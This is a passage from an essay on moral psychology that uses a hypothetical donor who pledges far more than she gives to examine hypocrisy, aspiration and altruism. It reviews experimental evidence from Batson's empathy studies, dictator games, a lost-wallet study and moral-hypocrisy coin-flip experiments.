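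However, a weak-willed student who wants a B+ would also be disappointed by a C+ and still not work harder. A student's response to an A is more informative. Suppose a payroll error sends the charity $3,000 of Marta's money. If she had been aiming for $300, she would ask for the other $2,700 back or give nothing for the next nine years. If she feels relieved and lets the charity keep it, she was probably aiming higher than she managed on her own.

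The thesis also risks being trivial. Schwitzgebel means that people aim for what is actually mediocre, whatever they believe about themselves. But most people will be near the average whether or not they aim for it, so finding them there is not evidence that they do. The thesis is substantial only if people change their behaviour when they learn how others behave, as those households may have done.

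Schwitzgebel's answer also assumes the kind of mistake it was supposed to make unnecessary. If Marta sincerely believes that she is aiming for 5% while she steers towards 0.5%, she is wrong about her own aim, and he suspects that people reach such beliefs partly by rationalising. This is close to the self-deception reading. His theory explains why Marta gives $300, but it needs another theory to explain why she believes she is aiming for $3,000.

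The best reply may be that people copy what their peers say as well as what they do. If everyone in Marta's office signs a 5% pledge and pays 0.5%, she has copied both. Her colleagues may understand the pledge much as people understand "we must have lunch sometime", in which case she hasn't misled them and needn't have misled herself. But if they would be shocked to learn how little she gives, they took her pledge at face value, and the gap between her pledge and her giving still needs explaining.

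### Learning to care

So far, this report has treated Marta's values as settled by the time she signed. Agnes Callard argues in her book *Aspiration* that people can work towards values they don't yet fully have. Someone who doesn't love classical music may take a class hoping to come to love it.

This student has no obvious reason to go to the class. The best reason is how good the music is, but if she could already appreciate that, she wouldn't need the class. If she goes only to get something she already wants, such as a friend's admiration, she isn't trying to acquire a new value. Callard argues that the student acts on a reason she only partly grasps. She has heard enough to suspect that the music is better than it sounds to her. When a slow movement bores her, she blames her own ear and listens again, and she expects to understand later why the class was worth attending. Callard calls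 such reasons "proleptic", because they anticipate an understanding that the person doesn't have yet.

After seeing the photograph of the flooded street, Marta felt for an evening that the people who lived there mattered as much as her neighbours. The feeling had faded by morning, but she suspected it was right, and she may have signed the pledge because she wanted to see it that way all the time. If so, "I care about people in distant countries" exaggerates what she feels now but fairly describes what she is trying to learn.

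This differs from weakness of will, because a weak-willed person already appreciates why she should pay. Marta doesn't fully see the point yet, so it is not surprising that she often chooses the weekend at the coast instead. Her case also differs from mediocrity, because she is aiming to be better than she is, whatever her colleagues do.

In the Minds Almost Meeting conversation *Hidden Motives*, Hanson uses the same idea. He says that people's future values depend partly on small choices, such as what they read and whom they have dinner with, which are easier to control than the values themselves. Callard is surprised that he doesn't seem to suspect hidden motives behind these choices too. He does suspect them, but he says the music class will increase the student's appreciation whatever her reasons for taking it. So Marta could start having lunch with generous people because they are well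 connected, and become more generous as a result. Her values would really change, but this wouldn't be aspiration in Callard's sense unless she was also trying to become generous.

Hanson adds that people have some choice about whom they want to impress. He tells himself he is trying to impress people like Einstein and Newton, which lets him shrug off his colleagues' disapproval. Callard doubts that people have much choice, because if they did, they would choose an audience that approved of them, and they often want to impress people who disagree with them. If people do aim for the middle of their peer group, choosing more generous peers would be an effective way to become more generous. But someone content to be mediocre would have little reason to look for people who made her feel stingy, so if Marta does, it is a sign that she aspires to more.

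Later in the conversation, Callard calls an ideal "a way of keeping your goal in view". She worries that health policy experts who read Hanson's book will conclude that patients mainly want signs that someone cares. They might then design a system that provides more of these signs and neglects health. Hanson isn't persuaded that health care should be more devoted to health, and says it might be better to spend less on it. Callard's worry also applies to Marta. If a friend convinces her that she is really a 0.5% person, she may stop trying to be anything else, and the description will become true because she believed it. However, this shows only that an ideal can be useful, and Marta can keep aiming for 5% without telling anyone that she has reached it.

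### Aspiring without moving

Aspiration is also a convenient excuse. Marta could give $300 a year for the rest of her life and say each December that she is still learning to care. Because people who are still learning to value something are expected to fall short of their ideal, no one can prove her wrong from one year's bank records.

A defender of Callard could reply that aspiring takes action, not just a wish to be different. Someone who says she would love to love opera but never listens to any is not an aspirant. For Marta, the work might include reading about what happened to the flooded street, getting to know someone from the area, or giving a little every month and paying attention to what it achieves. If she does nothing of this kind, she isn't aspiring, however warmly she talks about the 5%.

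We shouldn't insist on success, because people can work hard at acquiring a value and fail. The music student might attend every class for three years and still be bored. But by then she would know that the class wasn't working, and if she still wanted to love the music, she would try something else. If Marta's giving rises from $300 to $500 and then to $800, that is good evidence that she is learning to care, although a pay rise or more generous colleagues could produce the same figures. If it stays at $300, we should ask whether she has changed her approach.

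Even if she sincerely aspires to be more generous, she is still bound by her pledge. The charity may have planned its year around the $3,000, and her hope won't fund those plans. She would have been more accurate in January if she had said, "I'm trying to become someone who gives 5%, and last year I gave 0.5%." Her friends would have been less impressed, but they would have had a figure to ask her about the following year.

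## Whether people help others for its own sake

Marta can fail to act on her concern for strangers, or learn to feel more of it, only if people can care about strangers' welfare for its own sake. If she wants the people in the flooded street to be safe only because her friends will admire her for helping, she has no deeper concern that her $300 could fall short of.

Philosophers call a desire instrumental if a person wants something as a means to something else, and ultimate if they want it for its own sake. A man who walks to Main Street for an espresso has an instrumental desire to go there. Egoists hold that all ultimate desires are self-interested. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, define altruism as motivation whose ultimate goal is to increase another person's welfare. On this definition, altruism needn't involve sacrifice, and helpers can enjoy helping as long as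 they don't help for the sake of the enjoyment. Someone who sends $50 to flood victims is probably pleased afterward, but people are usually pleased when they get what they want, so the pleasure doesn't show that it was the goal.

One act can serve several goals, so to learn which goal a person has, we have to watch what they do when those goals call for different actions. Batson and Shaw imagine Suzie, who one morning is unusually attentive to Frank, a well-off colleague. Frank can't tell whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. At lunchtime she gets two tickets from her father, and she walks straight past Frank to invite John.

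### Watching Elaine

In a story retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Thomas Hobbes gave money to a beggar and explained that this relieved his own distress at the sight of the man as well as the man's distress. If people generally help others to relieve their own distress, they should be just as willing to walk away when that would relieve it with less effort.

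Daniel Batson and colleagues tested this in 1981. Each participant watched what she thought was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, doing a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. (Elaine was acting, and the broadcast was a recording.) After the second trial, Elaine said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

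To raise or lower empathy, the researchers showed participants a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with values and interests either very like the participant's own or very unlike them. They also told some participants that they could go if they declined to help, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials. The table gives the predictions and the share who agreed to take the shocks:

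| Empathy | Leaving | Prediction if people help to end their own distress | Prediction if empathy makes them want to help Elaine | Agreed to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Easy | Low | High | 91% |
| High | Hard | High | High | 82% |
| Low | Easy | Low | Low | 18% |
| Low | Hard | High | High | 64% |

The theories' predictions differ only for people who felt high empathy and could easily leave, and nearly all of those people agreed to help. Each group had just 11 people, so 91% means ten people and 18% means two. But Batson and Shaw report more than half a dozen experiments with the same design and consistent results. A preregistered study of 680 people by William McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) also confirmed that empathy increases helping, although that finding alone doesn't show why.

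When the researchers told participants that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", even those who felt high empathy tended to leave if leaving was easy. People can want to help others for its own sake and still want to avoid pain more, so this result doesn't prove the egoist's claim that their real motive was selfish.

A better objection is that leaving the room might not have ended participants' distress. Someone who walked out on her suffering mother would go on thinking about her, and participants who identified with Elaine may have expected the same. They would then have had a selfish reason to help even when they could easily leave. In 2009 Eric Stocks and colleagues varied how easy participants thought it would be to stop thinking about the victim. Those who felt more empathy still helped more when they expected this to be easy.

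### Guilt, praise and good moods

People might also help to avoid disapproval. In an experiment by Jim Fultz, Batson and others, students read notes from Janet, a lonely freshman hoping to make a friend, and then had an unexpected chance to spend time with her. Some believed that Janet and the experimenter would know if they said no. Others answered in a sealed envelope and believed that nobody would know. Students who had been asked to imagine Janet's feelings offered more help than those who had not, even when their answers were secret.

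But they themselves would still have known, and might have felt guilty. So Batson and colleagues gave participants an excuse. Participants could take over someone's shocks only if they first passed a test, and the researchers told some of them that most students failed it. Anyone who just wanted a clear conscience could volunteer, do badly on purpose and blame the test. Participants with little empathy did worse when they believed the test was hard than when they believed it was easy, as if they were taking this way out. Those with high empathy did better when they believed it was hard. An excuse like this would suit Marta if she only wanted to feel that she had tried.

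If people help for praise or pride, they should be disappointed when somebody's troubles end without their help. In another experiment, participants expected to have a chance to spare someone electric shocks, and some then learned they wouldn't get it. The moods of those who felt high empathy improved more when the other person escaped the shocks than when the person didn't, even if the escape was due to luck.

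People who feel empathy may help because they hope to share the other person's relief. To test this, researchers let participants choose between hearing a second interview with someone in need and hearing one with somebody else. The researchers told them there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance that the person's situation would have improved by then. If people want to share the relief, they should choose the second interview more often as the odds rise. Participants with high empathy showed no such trend, and they chose the second interview more often overall than those with low empathy.

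Robert Cialdini proposed that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. Tests of this explanation gave less clear results. In two experiments by Batson and colleagues, participants with high empathy still helped when they expected something else to lift their mood, but Cialdini's group claimed weak support for its own view. Batson and Shaw think Cialdini's explanation is probably wrong, but concede that they may be wrong instead.

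### Feeling at one with the other person

Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997), in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, object that Batson tested selfish motives one at a time, in different situations. In an experiment that ruled out guilt, people might still have helped because they were sad, and vice versa. Marta could likewise give at the office for approval and at home to ease her conscience. An experiment that removed only one of these motives would make her look altruistic, because she would still give for the other.

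They also proposed a new alternative, that taking another person's point of view makes us see more of ourselves in that person, so helping them is partly helping ourselves. In their first study, 90 students imagined that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a relative had just lost their apartment. The students said how much they would help, with options that included doing nothing, driving the person around for a few hours and offering a place to stay. They also chose which of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles best showed the relationship, and rated how readily they would use the word "we" to describe it. In this study and two others, empathy no longer predicted helping once the researchers accounted for these measures of "oneness".

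The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, which Doris, Stich and colleagues revised in March 2025, replies that the measures don't support the objection. If Sophia saves at 30 so that she can live comfortably at 70, she is acting in her own interest, because she is the same person at both ages. But a student who draws a large overlap between herself and her sister doesn't think they are the same person. Cialdini and colleagues themselves say that only the "conceptual" identities merge, and that nobody feels the pain of another person's stubbed toe. The student therefore still knows that it is her sister who needs a bed. Batson's group ran two further experiments to correct what it saw as flaws in the method, and empathy again had an independent effect.

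Cialdini and colleagues also argue from evolution that helping people who probably share our genes can be selfish. This confuses the evolutionary reason for helping with the helper's own motive. Even Dan Williams separates the two when he discusses parental love.

Even if oneness explains why people help, it gives little support to Williams's view that people cooperate with those outside their family for personal advantage. A woman who helps a stranger because she sees herself in him isn't seeking a good reputation or a favour in return.

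### What philosophers make of the evidence

According to the encyclopedia, Batson has arguably made more progress on the question in four decades than philosophers made in two thousand years of argument and anecdote. In its assessment, he has made a strong case against many egoistic explanations but has not established that altruism exists.

Nobody has systematically tested whether fear of God could be an egoistic explanation for helping. Some of Janet's helpers may have believed that God would know what they did despite the sealed envelope, and helped her to avoid divine punishment. However, this explains the results only if they also expected God to be stricter with people who felt sorry for Janet than with people who didn't.

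The encyclopedia also describes explanations that are neither egoistic nor altruistic. People may help because they want to uphold a moral principle or comply with a social norm as an end in itself. They may also help out of habit, without any ultimate desire. Showing that altruism exists would require ruling out these explanations too, which Batson's experiments were not designed to do.

Marta could fall short of some of these alternatives, though, just as she could fall short of altruism. Suppose she wants to send the $3,000 because she thinks people with enough money have a duty to share it. She would not be an altruist in Batson's sense, but duty would matter to her for its own sake. Habit is different, because she could give out of habit without valuing anything about it.

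Research on small children gives some further support to the view that people help without expecting a reward. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children of about 18 months will cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy and their parents are not there. Rewarding them seems to make them less willing to help later, which would be surprising if they had been helping for rewards. But adults may have praised them for helping in the past, and these studies controlled for selfish motives much less thoroughly than Batson's did.

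Batson's results also suggest why Marta gives so little. On most days she feels no particular empathy for people abroad, and she can stop thinking about them by closing a browser tab. She is then like the participants who had little in common with Elaine and were free to leave, two in eleven of whom agreed to help. The evening she saw the photograph of the flooded street was an exception. The experiments show that someone like her can want to help for another person's sake, but they don't show that she wants to when she feels no particular empathy.

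### When nobody would know

In *The selfish myth driving modern economics*, Deutchman reports that people given $10 in the dictator game share just over a quarter of it on average, which he takes as evidence of an innate concern for others. But they may give because someone is watching. In 1994 Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues ran a version in which not even the experimenters could tell who had given what. Nearly two-thirds of the dictators gave nothing, though the rest still gave something.

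Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes (2006), in *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me*, had participants decide how to divide $10 with another person, then offered them $9 to leave the game. If they left, the other person would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game. Almost anyone would do better to stay, since a selfish person could keep all $10 and a generous person could keep $9 and give away $1. Yet about a third of participants took the $9.

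When the other person was never going to find out about the game, almost nobody paid to leave. So those who paid a dollar to leave when the other person would otherwise have found out seem to have done it to avoid looking mean. They might have wanted to spare the other person disappointment, but giving that person the dollar would have helped them more.

*Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (Cohn et al., 2019) reports more encouraging results. Research assistants handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, museums and other institutions in 40 countries. The wallets were transparent, so employees could see the contents, including the owner's email address. Employees contacted the owner about 40% of the time when the wallet held no money and 51% when it held the equivalent of about $13. In the three countries where the researchers also tested wallets holding about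 $94, the rate was 46% with no money, 61% with $13 and 72% with $94.

If the employees had cared only about money, they would have kept the fuller wallets more often. But they may have been protecting their view of themselves, since people the researchers surveyed said that keeping a wallet feels more like stealing when it contains more money. The best sign that employees cared about the owner is that they were about nine percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key in it than one without. The key was useless to them but valuable to its owner, and keeping it would hardly have made them feel more like thieves.

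The employees were not completely unobserved, because somebody had handed them the wallet and might have come back to ask about it. They also gave up something that had never been theirs, whereas Marta would be giving away part of her salary. Together, these studies suggest that much, but not all, generosity depends on an audience.

### First impulses and second thoughts

The psychologist David Rand argues in *The Cost of Cooperating* (2016) that we come to cooperate by default because cooperation usually benefits us in daily life, where we meet the same people again and they talk about us. In an anonymous game played once, we would at first cooperate out of habit, but keep the money if we had time to see that cooperating wouldn't benefit us. This is closer to the reverse of the usual picture of weak will, in which Marta's considered judgement is generous and her impulses are selfish.

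In 2012 Rand and two colleagues reported that people contributed more in a public-goods game when they had to decide quickly than when they had to wait and think. Rand later combined 51 experiments with more than 15,000 participants and found that people contributed 17% more on average when researchers encouraged them to rely on intuition.

This finding has not held up well. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of the 2012 experiments, following a preregistered plan. Among all participants, those the researchers hurried gave 0.4 percentage points less than those they made wait. In the original data, analysed the same way, the hurried participants gave 8.6 points more. If the finding were right, it would be a problem for the failure reading, because Marta's second thoughts would be the selfish ones.

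About two-thirds of the hurried participants in the replication missed the deadline. Among participants who kept to the time limits, the hurried group gave about 10 points more than the other group. That comparison is unreliable, though, because people who manage to answer within ten seconds may have been more generous to begin with.

In 2020 Amanda Kvarven and colleagues pooled 82 experiments and found a small effect in the direction Rand predicted. The effect was no longer detectable without six experiments that had told people to follow their emotions instead of their reason, which participants could easily have taken as a hint to be generous. So we have no good evidence that people's first impulse is to cooperate or that it is to be selfish.

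Rand also describes people who share the money even though they realise they could keep it, either because they believe sharing is right or because they expect to feel guilty otherwise. Those who believe sharing is right have the kind of value that people must hold if they are failing to live up to their values rather than deceiving themselves. Those who expect to feel guilty may have it too, since people seldom feel guilty about breaking a rule they don't accept.

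*Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (2016), by Jillian Jordan and colleagues, including Rand, tested whether people calculate less when others can see them calculating. Participants could help someone at a cost to themselves, and could check the exact cost before deciding. Another player then decided how much money to entrust to them. Participants more often helped without checking when that player would learn whether they had checked. Marta and Ines's model predicts this, and the result supports Williams's claim that people cultivate generosity that looks uncalculating because it earns them trust.

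Some of those who helped without checking were no doubt doing it for show, but on average they were also more trustworthy. They returned more of the money that the other player had entrusted to them, when they had nothing left to gain by it.

### What remains of Williams's claim

Batson's experiments don't directly refute Williams's claim that people value mutualistic cooperation only as a means, because the participants who offered to take Elaine's place weren't cooperating with her for mutual benefit.

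This defence narrows his claim. If mutualistic cooperation is defined as cooperation that people keep up because it benefits them, it follows that they stop when it doesn't. The substantial claim is that most of what people do for each other outside the family is mutualistic. The experiments can't test that claim, because the researchers chose situations without mutual benefit.

Rand found no relationship between how altruistic people were and how much they cooperated in repeated games, where the same people meet again and can repay each other. This offers Williams some support. Selfish people cooperate when it benefits them, as altruistic people do, so we can't infer from years of friendly dealings between two colleagues whether either cares about the other.

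Williams also concludes too quickly that people who value cooperation as a means cooperate for personal advantage. Marta may value the office collection only as a means of getting food to a flooded street. She would drop it if it stopped getting food there, and her reason would have nothing to do with herself.

His claim fits Marta's dealings with her friends better than it fits her gifts. The people who receive her money can't repay her, so her giving is mutualistic only insofar as she wants the good opinion of people who can. The exit experiment suggests that such opinions matter a great deal, and she may well give less than $300 in a year when nobody comes round collecting. But people have agreed to take shocks for a stranger when they were free to leave, and have offered to befriend a lonely student when they thought nobody would know if they refused. We have no reason to think Marta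 is incapable of the concern she professes, though she may feel it less often than she thinks.

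## Whether people know that they fall short

Marta may be capable of the concern she professes and still not know how rarely she acts on it. If she knows and lets her friends think otherwise, she is managing their impression of her. If she is deceiving herself, she must be missing or misdescribing something. She may not know that she gave only $300. She may know that she pledged $3,000 and gave $300, but never have compared the two. Or she may have compared them in December and decided that the pledge was never meant to bind her. Psychologists have tried to separate these possibilities by giving people a small chance to cheat while looking fair.

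### Two tasks and a coin

Daniel Batson designed the best-known of these experiments. A student learns that she will divide two tasks between herself and another student, whom she will never meet. One task can earn her raffle tickets for a $30 prize, while the other earns nothing and sounds dull. She decides alone. She is told that the other student, who doesn't actually exist, will never find out that anyone made a choice.

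*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, 1997) reports three small studies with 80 female undergraduates in all. In the first, the researchers said nothing about morality beforehand. Sixteen of 20 students took the better task for themselves, and only one said afterwards that this was moral. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) reports that, on a scale from 1 to 9 where 9 is morally right, those who took the better task rated their choice 4.4 on average, while those who gave it away rated theirs 8.4.

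In the second study, students received a coin and instructions suggesting that flipping it would be a fair way to assign the tasks. Ten of the 20 students flipped it, and nine of them then gave themselves the better task. The chance of a fair coin favouring at least nine of ten flippers is about 1%, so some of them had almost certainly ignored or adjusted the result. Nine of the ten who didn't flip also took the better task. Their ratings of their choice averaged 3.56, compared with 7.11 among those who took the better task after flipping. In the third study, the experimenter offered to assign the tasks, and students were more likely to accept when the assignment favoured them.

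The high ratings might have come from students who won the flip honestly. To separate these students from those who cheated, Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002), in *Moral hypocrisy*, put coloured labels on the coin and watched through a gap in the paper covering a window. According to Sie, students who lost the flip but took the better task anyway rated their choice at 5.56, compared with 3.89 for those who took it without flipping.

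A rating of 5.56 is just above the middle of the scale. Students who believed they had been fair, or who were lying to impress the researchers, would probably have given a higher rating. The rating would probably have been lower if they had recognized that they cheated and been willing to say so. The students who cheated seem to have felt that flipping the coin made their choice somewhat fairer, even though they ignored the result.

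### Misperceiving and not comparing

Batson and Collins (2011) argue in *Moral Hypocrisy* that excuses made up afterwards can help people feel moral, but that people must deceive themselves while they act to get the full benefit. They consider two ways people can deceive themselves like this.

A person who falls short of a standard may misperceive the act or avoid comparing it with the standard. Suppose a student flips a coin to decide whether she or another student gets the better task. If she misperceives the act, she sees the coin land on heads and decides that heads meant her, so she falsely believes that the coin gave her the task. If she avoids the comparison, she sees that the other student has won, takes the better task anyway and thinks about something else. She then has no false belief about the coin, and she could say what would have been fair if someone asked her.

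In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) tested whether people were confusing themselves about which side of the coin had won. They labelled each side with the person who would get the better task, but the results were no fairer. To test whether people were avoiding comparing their conduct with their standards, they put a mirror in the room, which was supposed to prompt the comparison by making people self-aware. Half of those who flipped the coin in front of the mirror took the better task, as one would expect from an honest flip. In a 1976 experiment that Ross (2011) describes, 71% of students cheated on an anagram task without a mirror, but only 7% cheated in front of one.

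Batson's group concluded that people cheat by not comparing their behavior with their standards. That would fit Marta's case, because she could know both of her figures and never compare them. However, labels on a coin don't rule out every kind of misperception. In experiments with a private coin or die, Pascual-Ezama found that some dishonest participants never tossed it, some tossed it and lied about the result, and some kept tossing until they got a result they liked. Someone who reports a toss she never made knows that she is lying, but someone who tosses again may tell herself that the first toss was practice, however clear the labels are.

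When the researchers hadn't mentioned fairness beforehand, the self-awareness produced by the mirror led people to adjust their standards to fit their behaviour, and they acted less morally. *Always the hero to ourselves* (Moore, 2016) describes a similar result from a 1958 study of schoolchildren, in which those who cheated became more lenient about cheating afterwards. People who notice a gap between what they do and what they think is right can change either one. If Marta did her subtraction, she might send the other $2,700, or she might decide that 5% was always an absurd figure.

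### A larger test of the mirror

Defever (2016), in *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy*, a master's thesis, repeated the experiment with Batson's own materials and 161 students. Some sat in a booth with no visible mirror, some faced one large mirror, and some had a dozen more around them. The mirrors made no detectable difference to how people used the coin. Two other studies, by Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, asked people online to flip a coin of their own to decide who would do five minutes of arithmetic and who would do twenty, for the same pay. The table shows how many used the coin in each case and how many of them then took the better task:

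| | Used the coin | Of these, took the better task |
|---|---|---|
| Batson, 1997, no mirror | 10 of 20 | 90% |
| Defever, no mirror | 28 of 55 | 68% |
| Defever, one mirror | 33 of 51 | 73% |
| Defever, many mirrors | 20 of 55 | 70% |
| Dong and colleagues, first study | 101 of 218 | 68% |
| Dong and colleagues, third study | 242 of 607 | 69% |

Batson's original mirror result came from only ten people who flipped the coin in front of the mirror. If people in that situation really took the better task 70% of the time, there would still be about a 15% chance that five or fewer out of ten would take it, so his result could easily be luck.

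The larger studies also suggest that people are more honest than the earlier figure of nine in ten implies. If everyone flips once and half of them win, then when 70% take the better task, about 40% of the losers have overridden the coin and the other 60% have accepted it. Defever recorded the flips on video and found a similar rate. At most 40 students lost, and 16 of them took the better task anyway.

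These 16 students provide better evidence about awareness than the mirror results do. Their labelled coin was hard to misread. When a questionnaire asked them for the most moral way to assign the tasks, 13 named an even-handed method or said they should have given the better task away. The other three said the decision had nothing to do with morality. So most of them could state a standard they had just broken. This is more consistent with Batson's idea that people avoid comparing their behaviour with their standards than with the idea that they misperceive the act.

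But perhaps the cheats had made the comparison and didn't mind much. They rated the morality of their choice at 5.06, compared with 7.71 for honest winners and 4.32 for those who took the better task without flipping. With so few cheats, the difference between 5.06 and 4.32 could be chance, so flipping may not have made them feel much more moral. If so, they weren't very deceived, because they knew and admitted that they hadn't behaved especially well.

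### Whether people plan to cheat

Someone who flips a coin while intending to ignore a bad result knows what she is doing. In *Moral hypocrisy*, Lönnqvist and colleagues (2014) think most hypocrites are like this. In three studies with 256 participants, they had people divide money in a dictator game. Some participants said one thing and did another, and people chose differently when the choice affected their payoffs. In the third study, people were willing to let an apparently fair coin decide only if they could fudge the result. The researchers infer that hypocrites don't deceive themselves, since people who believed in their own fairness would accept a coin they couldn't fudge.

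They also found that hypocrisy went with valuing conformity, which they take as a sign of wanting to look moral to others. This is weaker evidence, because people who value conformity may also want to believe that they behave properly. (An earlier version, Walkowitz, Lönnqvist and Irlenbusch (2013), in *Moral hypocrisy*, reported four studies with 320 participants and otherwise described the same pattern.)

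The second study by Dong and colleagues supports the idea that people look for a way out in advance. It replaced the private coin with a computerised randomiser, which secretly gave everyone the longer task. The instructions told participants beforehand that they would see the result and then start a task themselves, so they could tell that they would be able to ignore the result. About 72% chose the randomiser, compared with 46% and 40% who chose the coin in the other two studies. Of those who went on to start a task, 88% started the shorter one. They are very unlikely to have misread a sentence telling them which task to do. However, some may have suspected that the computer wasn't choosing at random, and the three studies recruited different people.

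Even if people choose a method they can fudge, that doesn't prove they intend to fudge it. Suppose Marta has signed three charity pledges that didn't ask for her bank details and thrown away a fourth that did. The pattern suggests that she chooses pledges she can break. But she may sincerely think the fourth form was too long, and never have consciously thought about backing out. If Robert Trivers is right, people can weigh such things unconsciously. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that hypocrites simply misjudge themselves, but not against every form of self-deception.

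Other evidence suggests that many people flip in good faith. In a follow-up to Batson's experiments that Sie describes, participants could have the experimenter flip the coin, so they could not cheat. Of those who wanted to use a coin, 80% let the experimenter flip it. When poor performance on the worse task could lead to mild electric shocks, only 25% did, and half of the participants just gave themselves the safer task. So many people seem willing to be fair until they have too much to lose, as the failure reading would predict.

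Lin and Miller (2021), in *A dynamic perspective on moral choice*, reinterpret the whole pattern along these lines. They suggest that people flip the coin hoping to win both the better task and a clear conscience, and look for an excuse to take the better task only after they lose. One of the two researchers describes results from their four studies in *We All Want to Be Good*, an article for INSEAD Knowledge.

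In the first study, people rated how happy they would be with various outcomes on a 7-point scale. On average, they gave 5.91 to getting the better task by winning a coin flip, 5.24 to simply taking it, and 3.58 to losing it on a flip. An honest flip gives an even chance of 5.91 or 3.58, which averages about 4.7, so going by these averages, anyone who cared only about feeling happy with the outcome would take the task outright. Yet in the second study, 495 of 804 people let a randomiser decide who would get a task with a possible $10 bonus, even though they knew the result would be final. They must have wanted something besides the best expected outcome, perhaps fairness or the appearance of fairness.

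This is hard to reconcile with Lönnqvist and colleagues' finding that people accepted a coin flip only if they could cheat on it. The stakes might explain the difference, since Lönnqvist's coin decided payoffs directly while Lin and Miller's decided who got a chance of a bonus. Lin and Miller had also reminded people that a coin flip was considered fairest.

Their other studies looked at how people excuse ignoring the coin. People thought this was easier to justify if flipping it had been optional, because the person could say that she might have taken the better task from the start. In the final study, 54% chose a randomiser they were free to ignore. Most of those who lost assigned the tasks as if following the result, but about half of them lied and took the better one. Some other losers clicked a button to undo their choice of the randomiser, then assigned themselves the better task as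 if they had never seen the result. Winners were much less likely to do this, so it wasn't just careless clicking.

Someone who undoes her choice has seen that she lost. She may be hiding the loss from the researchers because she thinks they will see only her final answer. If she knew that the computer was recording every click and still undid her choice, she could be fooling only herself. Without comparing people who know about the recording with people who don't, we can't tell impression management from self-deception.

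The people who won the coin toss may know themselves least. If half of the losers lied about the result, roughly half of the winners would presumably have lied too if they had lost. They never find out, and can believe that they accepted the result because they are fair. Similarly, if Marta had received an unexpected $3,000 bonus in the year she made her pledge, she might have paid in full and learned nothing about what she would do in an ordinary year.

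### Whether the participants broke a standard of their own

All of this assumes that people who took the better task had fallen short of something they believed in. Fernandez-Dols, Aguilar and colleagues (2010) doubt this in *Hypocrites Or Maligned Cooperative Participants?*, arguing that Batson's instructions made two contradictory demands. Participants were explicitly allowed to pursue their own interests in private, but the questions afterwards invited them to pay lip service to a higher standard. When the researchers removed either demand, the apparent hypocrisy disappeared.

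If they are right, the low self-ratings were mostly polite agreement with the experimenter. This could apply even to Batson's first study. Nobody had mentioned morality beforehand, but students may have inferred from the question about it what sort of answer was expected. Defever replies that participants didn't simply follow hints. Half never flipped the coin, and 44% didn't name an even-handed method such as the coin when asked for the most moral choice.

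Sie also questions whether the participants did anything wrong. Suppose two people kneel to help a stranger pick up spilled groceries and both see an expensive bracelet at once. It seems fair to give each an equal chance of it. But if one person gets there first and sees the bracelet, she needn't give an equal chance to someone who arrives a moment later. Sie thinks Batson's participants were more like the person who got there first, because they had the choice and the other student was nowhere in sight. The researchers brought up fairness, which suggested a principle that people don't normally follow in such situations.

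Sie argues that the experiments show how strongly people respond to anything that looks like a moral principle. Participants gave themselves lower ratings for breaking a rule they might reject on reflection, and some fudged a coin toss so they could feel they had followed it. Someone who didn't care about morality would have had no reason to fudge the toss, since she could have taken the task openly, so people are tempted to deceive themselves because they do care.

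That explanation fits Marta fairly well. She may have accepted the 5% because the form presented it as what a decent person gives, and she now avoids her bank statement because she would hate to find that she isn't one. It excuses her less easily than it excuses Batson's participants, who never promised to flip the coin. It also leaves open whether she dreads the statement because people abroad are going without or because she wants to be the sort of person who gives.

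Dong and colleagues have some evidence for the second possibility. In their largest study, telling some participants that they were more moral than most people raised the share who chose the coin or gave away the better task from 43% to 51%, but had no detectable effect on how many cheated after choosing the coin. People who said that being moral was important to them also made the fairer first choice more often, but cheated with the coin just as much. Thinking well of themselves affected the choice that others could see. But neither strangers nor the researchers could see who cheated with the coin, so these results don't show whether the people who cheated knew what they had done.

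### Choosing not to know

People can avoid recognizing that they fall short of their values by not finding out how their choices affect others. *Moral hypocrisy in economic games*, a review of the evidence, argues that people mainly pursue their own interests as long as they can appear fair to others and even to themselves. Not knowing the effects of their choices helps them appear fair to both.

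In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang ran a dictator game with a hidden payoff. Participants chose between two options, one of which paid them slightly more. They could see what each option would pay the other person only by clicking a button, which cost nothing. The option that paid the participant more was sometimes also better for the other person and sometimes much worse. Many participants didn't click, and they made the selfish choice more often than people who saw all the payoffs from the start.

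Someone who doesn't press the button knows that she hasn't looked. If she takes the larger payment, she can truthfully say that she didn't know it would hurt anyone. She doesn't need to hold a false belief to do this, so on the usual definition she isn't necessarily deceiving herself. She would be deceiving herself if she also came to believe that the other person had probably done well out of it.

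She might also have skipped the button because she was bored or in a hurry. In 2023 Linh Vu and colleagues pooled experiments of this kind and confirmed that many people avoid the information when they can, and that people are less generous when they can avoid it. They also found that people who chose to look were more generous than people who had to see it. This suggests that some of those who don't look suspect that the truth would push them into giving more. Others may not care enough to click. The experiments measure how common avoidance is, but a more careful comparison is needed to show how many people avoid the information because they care about it.

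In a 2005 study reported by Moore, Ehrich and Irwin found that shoppers who cared about the ethics of a product asked for that information too rarely when they wanted the product. A shopper who was lazy, or who didn't care about working conditions, would have no special reason to avoid the subject. The result supports Sie's claim that caring about morality can lead people to hide things from themselves.

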